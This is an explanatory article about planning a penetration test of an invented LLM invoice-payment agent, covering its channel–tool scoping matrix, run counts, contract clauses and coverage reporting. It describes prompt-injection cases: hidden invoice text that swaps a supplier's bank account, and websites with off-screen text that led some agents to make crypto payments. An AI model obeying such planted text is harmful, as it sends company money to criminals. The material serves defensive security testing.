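This example is invented, including the company, the agent, and the agent's accounts and permissions. A building-supplies wholesaler employs eight clerks to pay supplier invoices, and its developers have built them an LLM agent called the invoice assistant. A clerk opens an invoice and asks the assistant to check it. The assistant reads the supplier's email and the attached PDF, sometimes looks at the supplier's website, compares the amounts with the company's records, and sets up or changes the payment.

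### The first call

The wholesaler's IT manager phones a testing firm and asks for a two-week test of "a chatbot that reads invoices". The tester asks what the company fears most, and the IT manager says a payment to a criminal's bank account. The criminal probably isn't a clerk and is more likely to pose as a supplier or take over a real supplier's mailbox. If the tester took the request literally, they would get a clerk's login and spend ten days typing into the chat window, which would test a less likely attacker.

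The IT manager then lists four input channels (staff chat, supplier email, PDF attachments and supplier web pages) and five tools. A captured request shows a sixth tool, a Python interpreter that came with the agent framework. Once the client has supplied the rest of the information, the inventory looks like this in short form:

| Tool | What the model supplies | Account it runs under |
|---|---|---|
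| Ledger lookup | A supplier number | A read-only service account |
| SQL report | A whole database query | The clerk's own database account, which can't change data |
| Python interpreter | Code | A service account in a container that all the clerks share |
| Send email | Recipient, subject and text | The clerk's own mailbox |
| Write shared file | File name and contents | The clerk's own account on the shared drive |
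| Update payment | Payment number, amount, date and bank account | `pay-agent`, which can change any payment |

### From 24 pairs to 17

Four channels and six tools make 24 channel–tool pairs. For each pair, the test has to establish whether text from that channel can make the assistant call that tool, and what the call can then do.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built their test set in a similar way for *LivePI*, which tested the OpenClaw assistant on a real server with test email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. They combined seven input channels, 12 ways of presenting an attack and five attack goals, then ran the 169 of the 420 combinations that were feasible. The wholesaler's tester instead shortens the list by removing pairs that can't give anyone extra authority.

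The tester first drops the ledger lookup from the scope, which removes four pairs. Its only argument is a supplier number, and the harness rejects any number except that of the supplier whose invoice is open. A hostile supplier could at most make the assistant look up that supplier's own balance. The tester reads the check in the code and confirms that the tool returns only numbers and dates. If it returned free text, such as payment notes from suppliers, the ledger would be a fifth input channel.

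The tester next drops three staff-chat pairs from the scope: SQL report, send email and write shared file. These tools run under the clerk's own account, so a clerk who types a request can't do anything they couldn't already do by hand. If a clerk pastes a supplier's words into the chat, the tester treats that text as supplier email.

The remaining 17 pairs are marked "test":

| Channel | Ledger lookup | SQL report | Python interpreter | Send email | Write shared file | Update payment |
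|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chat | Out: checked argument | Out: own account | Test | Out: own account | Out: own account | Test |
| Supplier email | Out: checked argument | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| PDF attachments | Out: checked argument | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Supplier web pages | Out: checked argument | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |

Fifteen of the 17 start with text a supplier wrote. Suppliers have no account at the wholesaler, so any call their text triggers runs with authority they lack, whether the clerk's or a service account's. This is why the SQL report is out of scope for staff chat but in scope for email.

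The attacker is most obvious for the pairs that end in a payment. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an invoice whose hidden text makes a financial assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. Staff who process invoices in bulk can't be relied on to notice the change.

Web pages are a realistic channel too. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that the security company Zscaler found a site with off-screen text telling agents to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tested in a sandbox made the payment.

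The other two pairs begin with staff chat. The interpreter's container can reach internal servers and holds a key to the company's document archive, and a clerk isn't supposed to have access to either. The payment tool is privileged because the payment system requires the finance manager's approval when a clerk enters a new bank account, but not when `pay-agent` does. The assistant shows the clerk a confirmation button instead, so the same clerk can request a change and approve it.

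### Minimum coverage in four layers

OWASP's AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the execution of tools, the infrastructure underneath, and communication between agents. Following its advice to set minimum coverage beforehand, the wholesaler and the tester agree on this:

| Layer | What the tester examines | Agreed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | Whether text from a channel makes the model write the tool call | 59 runs on each of 17 pairs, with at least six attack texts per pair |
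| Tool execution | What the harness and the receiving system do with a crafted call | One direct test for each of five tools |
| Infrastructure | Secrets and network access in the container, and whether the agent can alter its own logs | One check of each |
| Communication between agents | Nothing, because the assistant has no contact with other agents | None, with the reason on record |

Without this table, the tester could spend the full two weeks on the first layer, and the firm could still truthfully report that it had tested the agent.

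The direct tests come first. After a call that should work, each one tries something that shouldn't:

- For the SQL report, a query for contract prices from a clerk who may not see them. If it succeeds, the tool isn't using the clerk's account, and the staff-chat pair comes back into scope.
- For the Python interpreter, code that lists the secrets and internal servers within reach.
- For email, a message to an address that has nothing to do with the invoice.
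- For the shared drive, a file outside the invoices folder.
- For payments, a new bank account without the finance manager's approval.

A direct test can shorten the rest of the work. If the payment system refused every bank account that the finance manager hadn't approved, the tester could stop trying to redirect payments through any of the four channels and look only at changes to amounts and dates. Restricting the email tool to the supplier on the open invoice would help less than it seems to, because that supplier may be the attacker and would receive whatever the assistant sent.

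### 1,003 runs

In an end-to-end run, a script starts a fresh session, delivers a planted email, PDF or web page, and asks the assistant to check the invoice, as a clerk would. For the two staff-chat pairs, the script types the attack as a clerk. In every run, it then searches the tool trace and the receiving system's log for that run's marker. At 59 runs a pair, the 17 pairs need 1,003 runs. Assuming 30 seconds each, they take about 8.4 hours one after another. The tester should replace the 30-second assumption with a measurement on the first day.

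For payments, the script also presses the confirmation button, so the results show how often a false payment reaches the clerk's screen but not how often a clerk would approve it. The tester compares the screen with the logged arguments and finds that the screen shows the supplier's name and the amount but leaves out the bank account.

Most of the cost is the tester's time. This is a plausible plan, including PTES's 20% for interruptions:

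| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Attacking as an outsider, before reading any documents | 1 |
| Checking the inventory and the test copy | 1 |
| Direct tests and infrastructure checks | 1 |
| Writing and revising attack texts, and reading traces | 3 |
| Sequences of two tools | 1 |
| Report | 1 |
| Interruptions | 1.6 |
| Total | 9.6 |

A flat price per pair would be a poor way to charge for this test, because a payment pair at the wholesaler could easily take three times as long as a SQL report pair. PTES describes a similar problem with testers who quote $1,000 for each of 100 network addresses, then charge the same rate for a single critical application that takes far longer.

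A clean set of 59 runs rules out only fairly frequent failures. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. If one of the wholesaler's pairs had that rate, 59 runs would find nothing 89% of the time. The tester would need 1,497 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That is too many for all 17 pairs, but it is worth doing for the four payment pairs because they involve the call the company fears most. Those runs would take about 50 hours, which fits into a weekend.

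### When the budget is smaller

Suppose the wholesaler will pay for only five days. The tester ranks the pairs by how much damage the tool could do and whether the company could reverse it:

| Rank | Tool | Pairs | Damage | Can the wholesaler reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update payment | 4 | Money goes to a criminal | Sometimes, within days |
| 2 | Python interpreter | 4 | An outsider's code runs next to the archive key | It can replace the key but can't recall copied documents |
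| 3 | Send email | 3 | A supplier receives its competitors' prices | No |
| 4 | Write shared file | 3 | A colleague opens a planted file | Yes, if someone notices in time |
| 5 | SQL report | 3 | The assistant reads data the supplier may not see | No data leaves unless another tool sends it |

According to Kim in *How AI is changing the fight against invoice fraud*, a company has 48 hours to cancel an ACH transfer, a common US bank payment, and five days to begin a reversal. Kim is the finance chief of a company that sells invoice software, so has an interest in stressing these deadlines. Still, a clerk who learns of a fraudulent payment when the real supplier complains a month later has missed both deadlines.

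A spending limit is not a good reason to rank payments lower. The site that Zscaler found asked for very small sums, which Zscaler suspects was meant to keep each payment within an agent's limit. Approval outside the agent is a better reason. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance chiefs who tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so the agent can't alter the payment afterwards. If the wholesaler did this and the direct test confirmed it, the payment tool would drop below the Python interpreter.

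OWASP's severity factors include persistence across sessions as well as irreversibility. A planted file stays on the drive after the session ends, so another tester might reasonably rank it above email.

Five days leave about four for work after allowing for interruptions: one each for the inventory, the direct tests, the attack texts and the report. At an hour's writing per pair, the tester can cover the eight pairs in the top two ranks, which need 472 runs. Each cut leaves something unknown:

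- *Nine pairs without end-to-end runs.* The direct tests still show what the email, file and SQL tools would do, but nobody learns how easily a supplier's text can trigger them.
- *No day as an outsider.* The report can't say how much a stranger could work out without documents.
- *No sequences.* Nobody learns whether the assistant would run a SQL report and then email the result.

Every version of the plan keeps the five direct tests, because they cover the downstream half of all 17 pairs in one day. Halving the runs per pair would not be worthwhile, because it would save about four hours of machine time but almost none of the tester's, and would roughly double the failure rate that could go undetected despite a clean result. Ten runs with stock attack texts on each of the nine dropped pairs would take 45 minutes and would at least catch an attack that works a third of the time.

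The evidence for dropping a whole channel from the scope is weak. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, planted web posts were the least successful channel. None of the 50 attacks worked on four of the five models, but ten worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GLM-5, half of the attacks in local files worked, but only 6% of those sent by email did. On Claude Opus 4.6, one emailed attack worked and none in files did. The ranking of the channels therefore depends on the model, and each attack ran only once.

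How the harness labels a channel may matter more. All 15 group-chat attacks worked on every model that Zhao and colleagues tested. They found that OpenClaw gave group messages the same label as its user's own requests when passing them to the model, but labeled tool results differently. The wholesaler's tester should check how the captured requests label supplier email. If it has the same label as the clerk's own requests, the email pairs should come first within each rank.

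### The clauses

The wholesaler chooses the ten-day test. The signed document names the people, dates and phone numbers, attaches the inventory and the matrix, and contains these clauses:

1. **Systems.** The tester may attack the test copy of the invoice assistant, its container, the test mailbox, the test folder on the shared drive, the test database and the dummy payment service. The tester must not attack anything else, including the production assistant and the connection to the bank.
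2. **Accounts.** The client supplies logins for two clerks, only one of whom may read contract prices, and for one finance manager. The tester also plays an invented supplier, using a mailbox and a website that the tester controls. If the tester finds another credential, they report it the same day and don't use it without written permission.
3. **Permitted effects.** The tester may run queries that read data, run harmless commands in the container, send email to the invented supplier, write to the test folder, and change payments in the dummy service. To prove access to data, the tester records table names and file permissions and doesn't copy the contents. The tester removes every planted message, file and page by the end date, and the client checks.
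4. **Stop conditions.** The tester stops using a tool and phones the IT manager if a call reaches a real supplier, a production system or the bank, if a credential in the test copy turns out to work in production, or if the logs contain instructions that the tester didn't plant. Work with that tool resumes when the IT manager agrees in writing.
5. **Third parties.** The client obtains any permission that the cloud host, the mail host and the model provider require. If a host refuses, the tester uses a dummy in its place. If the model provider refuses, the tester carries out the direct tests only.
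6. **Exclusions.** The ledger lookup is out of scope because the harness accepts only the open invoice's supplier number. Staff chat is out of scope for the SQL report, email and shared-file tools because they run under the clerk's own account. Messages between agents are out of scope because the assistant has none. An exclusion ends when its reason stops being true.
7. **Untested pairs.** The report lists all 24 pairs. For a pair that fell short of the agreed minimum, it gives the number of runs and the reason, and doesn't record a pass.
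8. **Changes.** The client doesn't change the test copy until the tester has finished. Afterwards, the changes listed in the schedule reopen the scope.

Most of these clauses adapt ordinary practice. NIST notes that a halt often needs to cover only the systems involved in the incident. Clause 4 therefore stops only one tool, so a misdirected email doesn't hold up the SQL report.

Clause 6 gives reasons so that the wholesaler's developers can tell when an exclusion no longer applies. If a developer moved the report tool to a shared account, the exclusion of "staff chat to SQL report" would no longer apply, but it would still look valid without the stated reason.

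The freeze in clause 8 follows *Rules of Engagement*, a page in Microsoft's engineering playbook, which forbids changes to the running application until the test is complete so that nobody accidentally breaks an attack in progress. For the invoice assistant, the freeze includes the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model version. Microsoft also wants web application firewalls left on with automatic blocking turned off, to save the tester's time. The wholesaler can exempt the test accounts from lockouts for the same reason, but any filter that screens supplier email before the model reads it has to work as it does in production.

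The tester may also find a flaw outside the scope, such as an unpatched mail server. *Technical and Political Boundaries of Security Assessments* advises agreeing beforehand whom to contact about it, and cites a tester who reports every finding, in scope or not. Reporting the flaw doesn't give the tester permission to exploit it. PTES would require a signed statement of work before the tester did any further work on it.

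Both the finance director and the IT manager sign, because IT runs the assistant but the payments belong to finance. Devansh recommends a scope document of 10 to 20 pages and says that anything shorter is missing things. The wholesaler's clauses fit on two pages, and the inventory and the matrix add perhaps four. Listing every pair seems more important than length, though a company with 30 tools would certainly need more than six pages.

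### Reporting coverage

Every cell of the matrix gets an entry in the report. With invented results, four of them might read:

| Pair | Direct test | End-to-end runs | Entry in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF to update payment | Tool accepted a new bank account | 4 of 59 | Path confirmed, reproduction rate 7% |
| Web page to Python interpreter | Code ran and read the archive key | 0 of 59, six texts | Open downstream, and no success with these texts |
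| Supplier email to write shared file | Tool wrote outside its folder | 12 runs, then the test ended | Partly tested, open downstream |
| Staff chat to SQL report | Query ran under the clerk's account | None | Excluded, and the reason confirmed |

OWASP counts such gaps as findings, so the shared-file entry belongs with the other findings, where the finance director will see it, and not in an appendix on method.

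A full matrix doesn't give full coverage, because it covers only single tools. There are 60 possible sequences that start from one of the three supplier channels and use two of the five tools. At 59 runs each, they would take about 30 hours of machine time and far more of the tester's time. The tester spends the day set aside for sequences on those in which one tool reads and another sends, such as a SQL report followed by an email. The report names the sequences tried.

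Published test sets have gaps of this kind too. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) distilled each of three sets of agent safety tests into a short list of rules that would have prevented the failures in that set. They then gave agents those rules and generated new scenarios with the same tools. More than 20% of the new scenarios still ended in unsafe tool calls, and the share grew as they generated more. The scenarios involved ordinary users with ambiguous requests, not attackers, and the main results come from small models from 2024, so the percentage doesn't carry over to the wholesaler. But the growth suggests that a report should state how much testing it is based on, because more testing would probably have found more failures.

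### Changes that reopen the scope

Three months after the test, the wholesaler gives the assistant a long-term memory and lets it send requests to a purchasing agent. The memory is a new channel and the purchasing agent is a new tool, so the matrix now has five rows and seven columns, and the number of pairs rises from 24 to 35. Of the 11 new pairs, only memory with the ledger lookup is out of scope, because the supplier-number check applies to any channel. The other ten need 590 more runs, or nearly five hours, and the new tool needs a direct test. The purchasing agent also brings in the fourth layer, which clause 6 no longer excludes, so the tester has to find out whether the purchasing agent checks who sent a request.

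A developer may see both additions as minor, so the schedule to clause 8 lists the changes that matter and what each one reopens:

| Change | What the tester does again |
|---|---|
| A new input channel | Tests its pair with every tool that isn't excluded |
| A new tool | Runs a direct test, then tests its pair with every channel and any new sequences |
| A tool gets another account or wider permissions | Repeats its direct test and reconsiders all its pairs, including the excluded ones |
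| New people can write to a channel | Reconsiders that channel's pairs |
| Someone edits a check in the harness | Repeats the direct tests that depend on it, and rereads the ledger check |
| A new model version, new settings or new operator instructions | Repeats the end-to-end runs |

The results of the direct tests still hold after a change of model, because those tests didn't involve a model, but the reproduction rates don't. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT 5.6 Sol. A company that switched from Opus to Sol could therefore see attacks succeed ten times as often without changing its harness. The tester can rerun the saved texts in a single night. If any succeed, that is as informative as before, but if none do, that is weaker evidence of safety, because the tester tailored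 the texts to the old model.

A new plugin reopens the wholesaler's scope, but a new document needn't, because the test already assumed that a supplier could write anything in an invoice. Devansh argues that agents change too often for one-off tests, citing new plugins every month and new documents every day. But if each new document counted as a change, the scope would reopen every day, and clerks and developers would soon ignore the schedule.
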